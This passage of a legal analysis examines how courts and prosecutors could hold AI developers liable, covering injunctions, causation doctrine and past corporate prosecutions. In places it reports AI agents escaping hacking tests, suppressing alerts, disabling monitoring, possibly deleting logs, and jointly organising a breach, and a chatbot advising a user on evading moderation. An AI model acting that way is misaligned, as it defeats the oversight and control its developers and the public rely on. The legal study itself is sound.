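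Some orders are much easier to enforce than others. One plaintiff, Jane Doe, alleged that her ex-boyfriend had stalked her while experiencing delusions that ChatGPT had encouraged. She asked a court to make OpenAI cut off his access, prevent him from opening new accounts and notify her if he tried to use ChatGPT, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026). A judge can easily tell whether the company has closed an account. The table compares such orders with broader ones.

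| Order | How a judge could check it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a dangerous user | Account records | Does nothing about other users |
| Repair the test environment before more hacking tests | Outside engineers try to break out and report the results | A stronger model may find a gap that they missed |
| Report every loss of control within a few days | Compare the reports with the company's logs | The company cannot report what its monitoring fails to notice |
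| Get outside approval before training a stronger model | Look for the approval | There is no agreed standard and no official body to apply it |
| Stop training stronger models | Records of computer use | Competitors may continue |

Florida's request for independent guardrails comes closest to the fourth row. It sounds moderate because OpenAI could continue its work once approved, but the order would have to specify who gives the approval and what the company must prove. If the approver demanded proof that a model could never escape, no company could provide it, so the condition would amount to a ban. If the approver merely read the company's own safety report, the order would achieve little. A judge could instead require particular tests with minimum scores, but the tests would soon be out of date.

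Vague orders are also hard to enforce. A company that disobeys an injunction can be in contempt of court, so the injunction must describe what it forbids in enough detail for the company to know what would violate it. An order to "develop AI safely" would be too vague, but an order to disconnect hacking tests from the internet and have two outside firms inspect the barrier would probably be specific enough.

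### How a judge could supervise AI development

Few judges could inspect a test environment themselves, but courts have supervised technical work before with the help of experts. The 2002 judgment that settled the federal antitrust case against Microsoft set up a committee of three software experts, which lasted until 2011. They had access to Microsoft's source code and could interview its employees. A similar committee could examine OpenAI's test environments and logs, keep dangerous details confidential and report to the judge.

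But Microsoft had agreed to that arrangement, and a company fighting the order would cooperate less. The experts would also need something definite to measure, which New Mexico's proposal for a monitor at Meta lacked. California could offer measures such as the number of escapes, how long the company took to notice each one, and whether agents could switch off the software that watches them. For the last measure, Bonta notes in his complaint that OpenAI has admitted that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

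Speed would be a bigger problem than expertise. The Microsoft committee supervised products that changed over years, but a developer can alter a model in days, and a barrier that contained one model may not contain the next. The judge would therefore need to let the experts approve routine changes quickly and bring only serious disagreements to court. That would give a few experts a lot of power over the company, and OpenAI would argue that such power belongs to a regulator authorised by the legislature. The Florida gun decision supports that argument.

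A badly written order could make AI more dangerous. A company that risks contempt whenever an agent escapes might run fewer hacking tests. It could then release models whose abilities nobody has measured and still comply with the order. To prevent this, a judge should require the tests as well as the barriers around them, and punish the company more severely for hiding an escape than for reporting one.

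## Proving that a developer caused the harm

California can ask a judge to make OpenAI repair its tests without proving that the tests injured anyone. Prosecutors who charge reckless endangerment or risking a catastrophe must prove a risk, but not a death. For manslaughter and most damages claims, the prosecutor or plaintiff must also prove that the defendant caused a particular result.

The endangerment offences replace the difficulty of proving causation with the difficulty of proving danger. After a factory explodes, the danger is obvious, and the parties dispute what set off the explosion and who is to blame. Before it explodes, the prosecutor has to prove the danger itself, usually through experts. In an AI case those experts would disagree, and some might not be allowed to testify. New York and Pennsylvania admit novel scientific testimony only if specialists generally accept the method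 behind it, and there is no accepted method for calculating the chance that a training run ends in catastrophe. An engineer who had watched a model break out of a test could describe what happened, but the court might exclude a forecaster's testimony that the risk of extinction was one in ten.

### Two steps from conduct to harm

Once somebody has been hurt, courts usually assess causation in two steps. First, the defendant's conduct must be a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. This test alone is far too broad, since a gunman's grandparents are a but-for cause of his crimes. The conduct must therefore also be a proximate cause, meaning that it led to the harm foreseeably and directly enough for the law to assign responsibility.

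The New York case *People v. Ballenger* shows the difference. A driver caused an accident, traffic slowed behind it, and people died in further collisions. The judges found the first step easy, because without the original accident there would have been no slow traffic to run into. The harder question was whether the driver was a "sufficiently direct cause" of the deaths, which in New York depends on whether the driver should reasonably have foreseen them.

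When two causes are each enough to do the damage, the but-for test has the strange result that neither counts as a cause. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, each fire-starter can argue that the house would have burned anyway. Many courts, including California's in negligence cases, avoid this result by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects causation to decide negligence and wrongful death suits over chatbots, and expects the outcomes to depend heavily on the facts of each case.

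### The robbers and the chewing gum factory

On a freezing night in December 1970, Kibbe and Krall robbed George Stafford, who was very drunk, and pushed him out of their car beside a rural road in New York State. His trousers were around his ankles, he had no shoes or coat on, and his glasses were still in the car. Within about half an hour, a student driving a pickup truck hit and killed him as he sat in the middle of the lane. The robbers blamed the driver, but New York's highest court upheld their murder convictions in *People v. Kibbe* (1974), because Stafford would have frozen if he had stayed where he was, and the only other place he could go was the road.

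Six years later, the same court threw out charges over a factory explosion. Warner-Lambert made chewing gum in New York City and used a powder to keep the gum from sticking to the machines. In February 1976 the company's insurer warned that there was enough dust in the air to explode, and recommended an exhaust system. Managers decided instead to phase out the powder by modifying the machines, but by November they had modified only one. On November 21 a small explosion at one machine set off a much larger one, which injured more than 50 workers, six of whom died.

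A grand jury charged the company and four of its officers and employees with manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide. In *People v. Warner-Lambert Co*, Judge Jones (1980) accepted that they had known of a "broad, undifferentiated risk" and assumed that it was substantial and unjustifiable. But prosecutors could not prove what had ignited the dust. It might have been a spark from a breaking machine part, or liquid oxygen that had formed on the supercooled metal, which prosecutors had not shown that anyone foresaw. They argued that the trigger was irrelevant and that the defendants would be guilty even if lightning had caused the explosion. The court thought this would make the defendants guarantors of everyone's safety, and dismissed the indictment. It said the explosion was like a hypothetical case in which Stafford was hit by an aeroplane making an emergency landing, which the robbers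 could not have foreseen.

The court applied the same reasoning to another explosion in *People v Roth* (1992). It found the cause speculative, although a dissenting judge noted that a fire investigator had been 99.9% certain that a high-pressure washer had caused it.

A charge of reckless endangerment might well have succeeded against Warner-Lambert. The dust was dangerous from February onwards, whatever later ignited it, and the defendants knew about it.

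### When nobody can say how it would happen

These decisions would be a serious problem for a prosecutor after an AI catastrophe. People who fear advanced AI often argue that a system more capable than its makers would find a route to disaster they had not imagined. If they are right, the company can say that the route was unforeseeable. The prosecutor's evidence that the model was dangerously unpredictable would then support the company's claim that nobody could have foreseen the deaths.

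Much depends on how precisely the prosecutor has to describe what the company foresaw. Many engineers could predict that an agent trained to find software flaws might use one outside its test, but hardly anyone could predict that it would use a particular flaw in a particular hospital's software. *Warner-Lambert* favours the narrower description. The *Model Penal Code* is more favourable to prosecutors. Under section 2.03, which Pennsylvania has copied, an unexpected result still counts if it involves the same kind of harm as the probable one and is "not too remote or accidental". The Warner-Lambert explosion was the kind of harm the company's insurer had warned about, even though its trigger was unexpected.

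A Massachusetts case is a better precedent for prosecutors. In 1942 a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people, many of whom could not get out because exits were locked or hidden. In *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944), the state's highest court upheld the owner's manslaughter convictions, although prosecutors had not shown that he was to blame for the fire. It was enough that people died because he had recklessly failed to protect them from a fire, whatever its cause. A prosecutor following this approach would focus on the missing or faulty safeguard, such as a barrier that failed or an alarm that nobody monitored. She would not need to explain why the model did what it did, but she would have to prove that a working safeguard would have saved the victims.

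A prosecutor might also have better evidence of what triggered the harm than the gum factory's prosecutors had. The explosion there destroyed much of the machine where it began, whereas AI agents usually leave logs. Investigators could read what the agents in the July 2026 breach wrote to each other. The prosecutor would lose this advantage if an agent deleted its logs or continued running on computers that nobody was monitoring.

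### A user's crime

Courts used to treat a deliberate crime by someone else as breaking the chain of causation. In a Kentucky case from 1910, a railway spilled petrol in a street and a man lit a match. The court held that the railway could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire. Courts today are more willing to hold a defendant responsible for another person's crime if it was foreseeable, especially if the defendant failed to take a precaution meant to prevent such crimes. The defendant also doesn't have to be the only cause. In *People v DaCosta* (2006), New York's highest court upheld a manslaughter conviction over the death of a police officer who had been chasing the defendant, although the defendant relied on *Warner-Lambert* and blamed the officer's own decision.

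Michigan courts have applied this reasoning to a mass shooting. In 2021 a 15-year-old, Ethan Crumbley, killed four students at his school with a pistol his father had bought for him. That morning, teachers had shown his parents a violent drawing he had made, and his parents had left him at school. A Michigan appeals court held in 2023 that a jury could find his crime reasonably foreseeable, and juries convicted both parents of involuntary manslaughter the next year. The parents knew their son, knew he had access to the gun, and had seen the drawing. A chatbot company is in a similar position only if its staff have read a particular user's plans.

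OpenAI has relied on both steps of causation in the civil suits over the Florida State University shooting. In October 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss three of them, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes an earlier motion, in which the company said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That is mainly an argument about foreseeability. The point about factual information also supports a but-for argument, because ChatGPT may have made no difference if the gunman could easily have found the answers elsewhere, as OpenAI maintains.

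This argument is more persuasive for a question about how a shotgun's safety works than for advice on where and when to attack. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say Ikner, the accused, got advice from ChatGPT on which place and time would allow the most victims. The plaintiffs have to prove what caused the deaths of the two men who were killed, not why a shooting happened at all. Even if Ikner would have attacked anyway, he might have come at a quieter hour, and the two men might have lived.

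The family of one of the men, Tiru Chabba, also alleges that the conversations "emboldened and encouraged" Ikner, according to News From The States. That claim is harder to test, because a jury would have to decide whether the conversations changed Ikner's mind or only recorded what he already wanted. He and ChatGPT exchanged about 13,000 messages over 13 months.

In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the plaintiffs have a stronger case on foreseeability. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to tell the police about the shooter's messages (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). But the plaintiffs must also prove that a report would have prevented the attack, which depends on what the police would have done with it about eight months earlier. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel,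 2026) reports that the company had already banned the shooter, who then opened a second account. OpenAI also wants the cases heard in Canada because they involve local policing, mental health care, gun rules and schools. Even if a jury found that several of these contributed to the attack, that alone would not clear the company.

OpenAI gives its account of the conversations in a filing that the court unsealed in December 2026, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), lists the company's figures. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The shooter complained about the new model, threatened to switch to other AI tools, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. This supports the argument that ChatGPT was not a but-for cause. However, the refusals also help the plaintiffs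 to show that the danger was foreseeable, because each time the system had detected something wrong. Nor do the refusals show what happened when ChatGPT did answer. Mother Jones has reported that it advised the shooter on getting around OpenAI's moderation and on 3D-printing guns.

### An AI agent's unplanned act

In the breach case, no user chose to commit a crime, but OpenAI's lawyers might argue that the agents' own decisions broke the chain of causation between the company and the harm. A prosecutor would answer that an agent is the company's instrument, like a crane or a guard dog. Courts treat a free and informed human decision as a possible break in the chain because the person who made it can be held responsible. Nobody can convict or sue an AI agent, so treating its decision as a break would leave no one responsible.

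The prosecutor has the better of this argument but must still show that the harm was foreseeable, because even a crane can fail in a way that nobody could foresee. OpenAI could argue that it did not expect agents it had meant to keep apart to organise an attack together. The prosecutor would describe the events more broadly, as a hacking test with weakened safeguards and a faulty barrier, which makes the result hardly surprising. The warning signs in May are relevant to foreseeability as well as to the company's state of mind, because once an escape has happened, another is plainly foreseeable.

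Causation is less clear when a customer is involved. If a hospital connects an agent to its drug pumps against the developer's instructions, and the agent changes a dose, the hospital's decision may be the more direct cause. If the developer advertised the agent for that use, both may be responsible.

Ramakrishnan proposes a rule that would help civil plaintiffs with a related problem, proving that the developer was careless. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Victims of an escaped agent would then not have to identify the engineering mistake that let it out. They would still have to show that the agent caused their loss, and a criminal court could not use such a rule to excuse prosecutors from proving recklessness.

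### Several developers and one danger

Causation is even harder to prove when several companies contribute to the same harm. Suppose a region's emergency phone system fails if it receives more than 100 calls a second, and agents from several companies malfunction at once, with each company's agents making 40 calls a second.

| Companies involved | Total calls a second | Calls without any one company | Result |
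|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 40 | The system survives |
| 3 | 120 | 80 | It fails, and each company is a but-for cause |
| 4 | 160 | 120 | It fails, and no company is a but-for cause |

Adding a fourth careless company seems to clear the other three, although their conduct is no better. A civil court could avoid this result by using the substantial factor test, but a criminal court might not. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin along with several other drugs, and medical experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The US Supreme Court held that the dealer who sold it was not liable for the death under a federal drug law, because it was not enough that the heroin contributed. State courts may read their own homicide laws differently, but a developer would cite the case.

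Sometimes only one company's model caused the harm and nobody can tell whose. In 1980, California relaxed the requirement to identify the manufacturer for women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that many companies made to the same formula. A woman who could not identify the maker could sue companies with a substantial share of the market, and each would pay in proportion to its share. AI models are much less alike, since one may refuse a request that another answers in detail. In a criminal trial, a 40% market share would show at best a 40% chance that the company was responsible, far short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

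### The rival who would have done it anyway

Suppose a company releases a model in March and a terrorist uses it to kill 100 people. The company proves that a competitor was going to release an equally dangerous model in June, and argues that its own release only moved the deaths forward by three months.

This would be a poor defence to manslaughter. Everyone dies eventually, so every killer only brings a death forward, and a doctor who poisons a patient with three months to live is still guilty of homicide. The argument might reduce damages, however. In a New Hampshire case from 1932, a boy fell from a bridge, touched a live electric wire and died of the shock. The court held that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the electricity company owed little or nothing for the years he had lost. If each of the 100 terrorism victims would have earned $60,000 a year for another 30 years, their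 lost earnings come to $180 million. If the developer had shortened each life by only three months, the figure would be $1.5 million.

But the boy was already falling when he touched the wire, whereas the competitor's model had not yet come out. The company would have to show that the competitor would have released its model, that the model's safeguards would have been just as weak, and that the terrorist would have waited for it and succeeded. If a jury thought each of these was 70% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all three would be only about 34%.

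In the training case there is no death that the company could have hastened, and the rival matters only to whether the risk was justified. That depends heavily on whether the rival would train a model instead of the company or in addition to it. Suppose each training run carries an independent 2% chance of catastrophe. If the rival would train only if the company held back, the risk is 2% either way. If both train, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.96%, so the company has nearly doubled the risk, even though its rival was dangerous too. The second scenario is more realistic because competing developers usually train models at the same time.

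### How climate cases divide up the blame

Climate plaintiffs have long dealt with shared causation, and two kinds of study help them. Event attribution compares the actual climate with a simulated one without human emissions. If warming has raised the yearly chance of a certain heatwave from 1% to 4%, it accounts for three quarters of the present risk. Source attribution divides emissions among companies. In 2014 the researcher Richard Heede traced 63% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement, including about 3.5% from Chevron's products.

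In 2025 Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin applied a but-for test by running climate models with and without individual companies' emissions. They estimated that emissions linked to Chevron caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in economic losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. The upper figure is more than four times the lower one, and defence lawyers will emphasise that uncertainty.

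Courts have been cautious about holding individual emitters liable for climate damage. In 2009 a US federal judge dismissed a suit by Kivalina, an Alaskan village losing its land to erosion, partly because she saw no realistic way to trace the damage to particular companies. American climate suits since then have mostly been about which court should hear them and which law applies, not about the science. A German court went further in a case brought by Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer whose house stands below a glacial lake. He asked the energy company RWE to pay about 0.5% of the cost of flood protection, matching its share of historic emissions. In 2025 the court accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for its share. But he lost because experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next 30 years at only about 1%, which the court considered too low.

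Any estimate of one developer's share of the risk of extinction would be little more than an opinion. AI has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide, which has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. Computing power is the nearest measure, but a large model with strong safeguards may be safer than a small one that anybody can download. Researchers also cannot check a risk model against a long record of past AI catastrophes, as climate scientists check their models against past temperatures.

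For smaller harms, AI plaintiffs may be better off than climate plaintiffs. Nobody can trace one company's carbon dioxide to a particular flood, but a log can show which model answered a gunman and what it told him. Engineers could also give that model the same messages a thousand times, with and without a safeguard, and count how often it helps. The results would be good evidence of how the model would have responded with the safeguard. The jury would still have to decide what the gunman would have done if the model had refused.

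## When prosecutors charge companies, and when they do not

American prosecutors may decline to charge a crime even when they could prove every element, and judges seldom overrule them. How far endangerment law reaches in practice therefore depends partly on which cases prosecutors bring. They have had many chances to charge companies that put the public in danger.

### The Ford Pinto

On August 10, 1978, a van hit the back of a Ford Pinto on a highway in Elkhart County, Indiana. The Pinto burst into flames, and the three teenage girls in it died. The van's driver had reached down for a dropped cigarette, and the road had high kerbs and no shoulder to stop on, but the county prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, blamed the car. A grand jury he convened indicted Ford on three counts of reckless homicide (Becker, Jipson and Bruce, *The Pinto Legacy*). Cosentino alleged that the company knew the fuel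 tank was unsafe and sold hundreds of thousands of Pintos anyway. Ford argued that only Congress should decide whether criminal law applies to the makers of products involved in accidents, but this did not keep the company out of court. An AI developer would surely make the same argument.

Ford had far more money to spend than Cosentino did. It immediately hired a 185-lawyer firm to try to get the indictment thrown out, according to Cullen, Cavender and colleagues. Pulaski History's *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later* (2025), which reprints press reports from the time, puts the cost of Ford's trial team at more than $1 million. Cosentino worked part-time and had a budget of $20,000. The maximum fine was only $30,000, but Ford was also facing civil suits across the country. A California jury had awarded $125 million in punitive damages over another Pinto fire, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.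 A criminal conviction would have made the remaining suits much more expensive to settle.

The judge left the jury to decide only whether Ford had been too slow to recall the car in the 41 days before the crash, as *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017) explains. He refused to admit documents that Cosentino considered crucial, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors*. Ford called a former head of the federal highway safety agency, who testified that the 1973 Pinto was no more likely to catch fire than other small cars of that year. It also disputed but-for causation, arguing that the van had hit a stationary car at more than 55 miles per hour and that no small car's fuel system would have survived.

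The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980 after a ten-week trial. Some jurors said afterwards that they did not think the Pinto was safe, but the prosecutor had not proved his case. An AI developer would have the same advantages as Ford if its models were about as risky as its competitors' and its lawyers could keep internal documents from the jury.

### Mercury in the basement

Prosecutors have done better when a company endangers its own workers. Federal inspectors had repeatedly warned William and Edward Pymm, who ran Pymm Thermometer in Brooklyn, about mercury in the factory. In 1985 the inspectors learned that the company was also recovering mercury from broken thermometers in an unventilated basement that the Pymms had never shown them. Vidal Rodriguez, who fed the thermometers into a crushing machine, had worked for months without a respirator and suffered brain damage.

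Prosecutors charged the two men and their companies with assault, conspiracy, falsifying business records and reckless endangerment. As Justice Harwood explained in an appeal ruling, the most serious charge, first-degree assault, rested on the theory that the defendants had seriously injured Rodriguez in the course of a felony, which was hiding the basement from the inspectors. A jury convicted them on every count. The trial judge threw out the verdict, but two higher courts restored it, the second in Chief Judge Wachtler's opinion in *People v. Pymm* (1990).

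The punishments were light. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Pymm Thermometer*, an entry in a database of workplace crimes, records that each man received a $10,000 fine and six months of weekends in jail. After they served the time, an appeals panel overturned the convictions and ordered a new trial. The men then pleaded guilty to falsifying records rather than endangerment and agreed to pay Rodriguez $30,000, and the company pleaded guilty to assault.

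A more recent case did end in an endangerment conviction. In 2020 a doctor told Robert Peyser, who owned Kessler Thermometer on Long Island, that one of his workers had been exposed to toxic levels of mercury. Peyser changed nothing, and after a large spill in 2022 one worker fell into a coma and another needed a pacemaker. *Kessler Thermometer Corporation Pleads Guilty To Felony Reckless Endangerment*, from the Suffolk County District Attorney's Office, reports that in 2024 the company pleaded guilty to first-degree reckless endangerment, which requires depraved indifference to human life. It paid $75,000 in criminal fines, less than the roughly $97,000 that federal safety regulators imposed separately. Peyser pleaded guilty to misdemeanor reckless endangerment and received probation.

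So a New York prosecutor can obtain this kind of felony conviction, at least by agreement, but getting one against an AI developer still seems hard. The mercury cases had blood tests, official exposure limits and injured workers who could appear before a jury. Peyser had also ignored a doctor's specific warning, whereas an AI company would usually have taken some precautions and could argue that they were enough.

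### PG&E's fires

Pacific Gas & Electric, or PG&E, supplies power to about 16 million people in California. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. A federal jury convicted the company of six felonies in 2016, and the judge fined it $3 million and put it on probation for five years. PG&E was still on probation in November 2018 when one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people.

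In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of illegally starting a fire. The county's district attorney left out one death because he could not prove that the company had caused it, according to KPBS. The maximum fine was $10,000 for each death and $50,000 for the fire, and court fees brought the total to $3,486,950, or about $41,500 for each death charged, SFBay reported. Prosecutors considered charging individual employees but decided they lacked the evidence, so nobody went to prison. PG&E was also paying $25.5 billion in bankruptcy settlements over this and earlier fires, according to KQED.

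Other district attorneys noticed how small the fine was. When PG&E's equipment started two more large fires, prosecutors in six counties settled instead of seeking convictions. *PG&E Reaches $55 Million Deal to Avoid Criminal Charges* (Rodriguez and Liedtke, 2022) reports that five counties received nearly $30 million over the Dixie Fire, about 90 times the maximum criminal penalty, and that Sonoma County dropped 33 charges over the Kincade Fire in return for $20.25 million. A conviction in the Sonoma case would have brought a fine of $9.4 million, most of which would have gone to the state rather than the county. PG&E also accepted five years of independent monitoring, which Sonoma's district attorney, Jill Ravitch, considered the most important part of the deal.

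The table compares these outcomes with the other cases against manufacturers.

| Case | Charge | Outcome | Criminal penalty | Civil or regulatory payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, Pinto crash | Reckless homicide, 3 counts | Acquitted, 1980 | None (maximum $30,000) | $7,500 to each plaintiff |
| Kessler Thermometer | First-degree reckless endangerment | Guilty plea, 2024 | $75,000 | About $97,000 |
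| PG&E, Camp Fire | Involuntary manslaughter, 84 counts | Guilty plea, 2020 | About $3.5 million | Part of $25.5 billion for several fires |
| PG&E, Kincade Fire | 33 charges | Dropped, 2022 | None (maximum $9.4 million) | $20.25 million to the county |
| PG&E, Dixie Fire | None | Settled, 2022 | None (maximum about $330,000) | Nearly $30 million to five counties |
| PG&E, Zogg Fire | Manslaughter and other charges | Dismissed, 2023 | None | $50 million |

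Shasta County's district attorney at first refused to drop her manslaughter case against PG&E over the 2020 Zogg Fire, which killed four people. KION's *Judge dismisses all criminal charges vs. PG&E in fatal Zogg Fire* reports that a judge then issued a tentative ruling that she had "failed to identify a standard of care" that PG&E had broken. She agreed to drop the charges, and PG&E agreed to pay $50 million, according to Courthouse News. Electric utilities have detailed rules about trimming trees and inspecting lines. AI developers have far fewer rules to break, so if a prosecutor can lose on this point against a utility, an AI developer should find the argument even easier to make.

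Ravitch had earlier declined to charge the company over several fires in 2017. Her office said it would have had to prove "a reckless disregard for human life" beyond a reasonable doubt, according to The Press Democrat's *Sonoma County DA*.

### The tobacco inquiry

In the 1990s federal prosecutors spent almost five years investigating the cigarette companies. The investigation followed an April 1994 hearing at which seven chief executives told Congress they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Congressman Marty Meehan, a former prosecutor, sent the Justice Department a memo setting out possible charges of perjury, fraud and conspiracy. By 1998 more than a dozen lawyers and about as many FBI agents were working on the investigation.

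*The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*, by Bergman and Zill, describes what went wrong. Prosecutors gave up on perjury because the executives had testified only about what they believed, and it is hard to prove that someone does not hold a belief. The case depended on documents, and one investigator complained that the government got more informants from the Mafia than from the tobacco industry. In an earlier inquiry in Brooklyn, the volume of documents had overwhelmed investigators. A person familiar with it said they should have tried to prove specific crimes instead of reading a million documents to get the big picture. Time was also limited, since most federal crimes have a five-year limitation period, which for the testimony ended in April 1999.

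In September 1999 Attorney General Janet Reno closed the criminal investigation without charges and filed a civil racketeering suit the same day, according to News On 6's *Justice sues tobacco companies to recover billions* (1999). The government later won that suit. The investigation had earlier led to the conviction of a biotechnology company, which pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over the illegal export of tobacco seeds, according to the Justice Department's *Plant Company Pleads Guilty in Tobacco Fraud Investigation* (1998). Separately, an affiliate of R.J. Reynolds pleaded guilty to helping smugglers evade cigarette taxes and paid $15 million, but neither case concerned the danger of smoking.

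A prosecutor investigating an AI company would face the same problem of proving what someone believed. An executive who testifies that he thinks a model is safe commits perjury only if he thinks otherwise, and many people in the field hold uncertain and changing views. The prosecutor would probably have less trouble finding insiders willing to talk, since more than 1,100 employees of AI companies have signed a public letter expressing concern about the pace of development.

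### Purdue's two guilty pleas

Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, has pleaded guilty to federal crimes twice. In 2007 its affiliate Purdue Frederick admitted that it had misled doctors about the drug's potential for addiction and abuse. The company and three executives together paid $634.5 million. The executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors under the *Park* rule, which did not require proof that they knew about the false claims. They received probation and community service. A memo that became public in 2018 showed that prosecutors in Virginia had wanted to charge them with felonies, but senior Justice Department officials did not support those charges.

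Purdue's second set of crimes began in the year of its first plea. In 2020 the company admitted that it had misled federal regulators about its efforts to keep its drugs off the black market and had paid doctors illegal kickbacks. Judge Madeline Cox Arleo sentenced the company in April 2026 after hearing nearly seven hours of testimony from people harmed by opioids, according to Insurance Journal's *Purdue Pharma Receives $5.5B Sentence, Paving Way for Opioid Settlement* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Purdue Pharma's $5.5 Billion Criminal Plea Deal Approved by Judge* (2026) reports that she apologised to them and called the deal "the best choice that I have".

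The sentence was a $3.544 billion fine and $2 billion in forfeiture, but Purdue was bankrupt and will pay very little of it to the federal government. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the fine goes through the bankruptcy proceedings and that the government will credit up to $1.775 billion against the forfeiture for what Purdue provides to states and cities, which would leave $225 million of the forfeiture to pay. The civil settlement is larger, at $7.4 billion, and most of it comes from the Sackler family, who owned the company.

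The criminal case covered only the company, as HMP Global Learning Network notes, and prosecutors charged no member of the Sackler family. The family had taken more than $10 billion out of Purdue in the decade after the first plea, some of it to pay taxes. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected an earlier settlement because it would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits without the consent of everyone who might sue them. The Sacklers have denied wrongdoing. Under the new plan, they give up the company.

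Purdue will dissolve, and a new company with a public health mission will take over its business. That remedy would change much less at an AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic already operate as public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider the public interest as well as profit.

### Charging oil companies with endangerment

Some lawyers want prosecutors to charge oil companies over deaths caused by climate change. In *Climate Homicide*, Arkush and Braman (2024) note that prosecutors regularly bring homicide charges over unintended deaths. They argue that fossil fuel companies learned decades ago that their products would cause "globally catastrophic" warming and did not warn the public or cut back. Public Citizen, a consumer group where Arkush works, then published a memo for prosecutors on deaths in the July 2023 heatwave. In *Climate Prosecution as Climate Regulation*, Cho (2025)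 presents such cases as an alternative to regulation, which the Supreme Court has made harder.

Another memo, Public Citizen and Fair and Just Prosecution's *Charging Big Oil Companies/CEOs with Reckless Endangerment* (2024), is the nearest existing model for a case against an AI developer, because its case does not depend on anyone's death. It applies New York's endangerment statutes to companies such as ExxonMobil and Chevron. It argues that heatwaves, storms and floods now expose New Yorkers to a serious risk of injury, and that the companies increased that risk by producing fossil fuels and by deceiving the public about them, which delayed the move to cleaner energy. It also argues that the companies knew they were increasing the risk, since their own scientists had predicted the damage and they relied on those predictions to protect their own infrastructure.

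The memo concludes only that the case is strong enough for local prosecutors to open an investigation. If a company were convicted, a New York judge could release it on conditions, which might include restitution to victims of climate disasters and limits on its future conduct. Those conditions would be much more valuable than the fine, which New York normally limits to $5,000 for the misdemeanor or twice the company's gain from the crime, whichever is higher.

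A New York case could help prosecutors answer the objection that climate change endangers everybody a little and nobody in particular. In 1973 leaders of New York City's firefighters' union called a strike that lasted five and a half hours, although their members had secretly voted against it. A grand jury charged the leaders with recklessly endangering the people of the city by depriving them of fire protection. In *People v. Vizzini* (1974), a New York Supreme Court judge refused to dismiss the charges, and the leaders later pleaded guilty to one count of endangerment. Other judges need not follow this trial court ruling, but it supports the idea that removing a safeguard can endanger a whole city.

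Defence lawyers would also say that customers burn the fuel, that modern life depended on it, and that governments knew about global warming and encouraged drilling anyway. Their strongest argument is about each company's share of emissions. By the memo's count, ExxonMobil's emissions since 1965 amount to 3.15% of all carbon dioxide and methane emissions since the industrial revolution, and BP's to 2.57%. The statute requires conduct that "creates a substantial risk", and a jury might doubt that a 3% contribution meets that test. The deception theory is meant to get around this problem by making the company responsible for some of other people's emissions too, but it is hard to measure how much less oil the world would have burned if ExxonMobil had been honest.

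An AI case would be stronger than the climate case in some respects and weaker in others.

| What the prosecutor must show | Oil company | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Disasters that already injure and kill people | Escapes from tests and measured abilities, but no catastrophe |
| The company's contribution | A few per cent of worldwide emissions | Often one company's model, with logs to show what it did |
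| Awareness | Decades of internal research | Public warnings, safety reports and staff objections |
| Deception | A long campaign to cast doubt on the science | At most, false assurances about particular tests or safeguards |

The first row matters most because jurors are unlikely to convict a company of creating a danger if they doubt that the danger exists. A prosecutor in the training case would have to prove that it does, whereas the climate memo can assume it.

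Several elected officials in New York City supported the memo when it appeared, according to Public Citizen's *Big Oil, Fossil Fuel CEOs, Could Face Prosecution for Reckless Endangerment*. But no American prosecutor is known to have charged an oil company with homicide or endangerment over climate change. If prosecutors will not try the theory on harm this well documented, they are unlikely to try it first on the dangers of frontier AI, which experts still dispute.

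### What prosecutors gain and lose

Local prosecutors, most of them elected, handle most state crimes. A district attorney who charges a large company must pay for lawyers and experts from a budget meant for cases like burglary and assault. Ford spent at least 33 times the maximum fine on its defence, and a frontier developer could spend far more. The prosecutor would also need experts who understand the developer's models, and many of these experts work for the developer or its competitors.

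A prosecutor has more reason to accept those costs when the victims are visible. In Cosentino's case, three teenagers had died, and he had the support of the county's largest newspaper. But the attention faded. When Becker and colleagues tried to survey residents almost two decades later, 11 people completed the questionnaire and 38 declined because they could not remember the incident in any detail. Danger without victims attracts much less attention to begin with. The fires in the table above suggest that deaths make charges more likely. The Camp and Zogg fires killed people and led to manslaughter charges, while prosecutors settled over the Dixie fire before filing any charge, partly because the maximum penalty without a death was so low.

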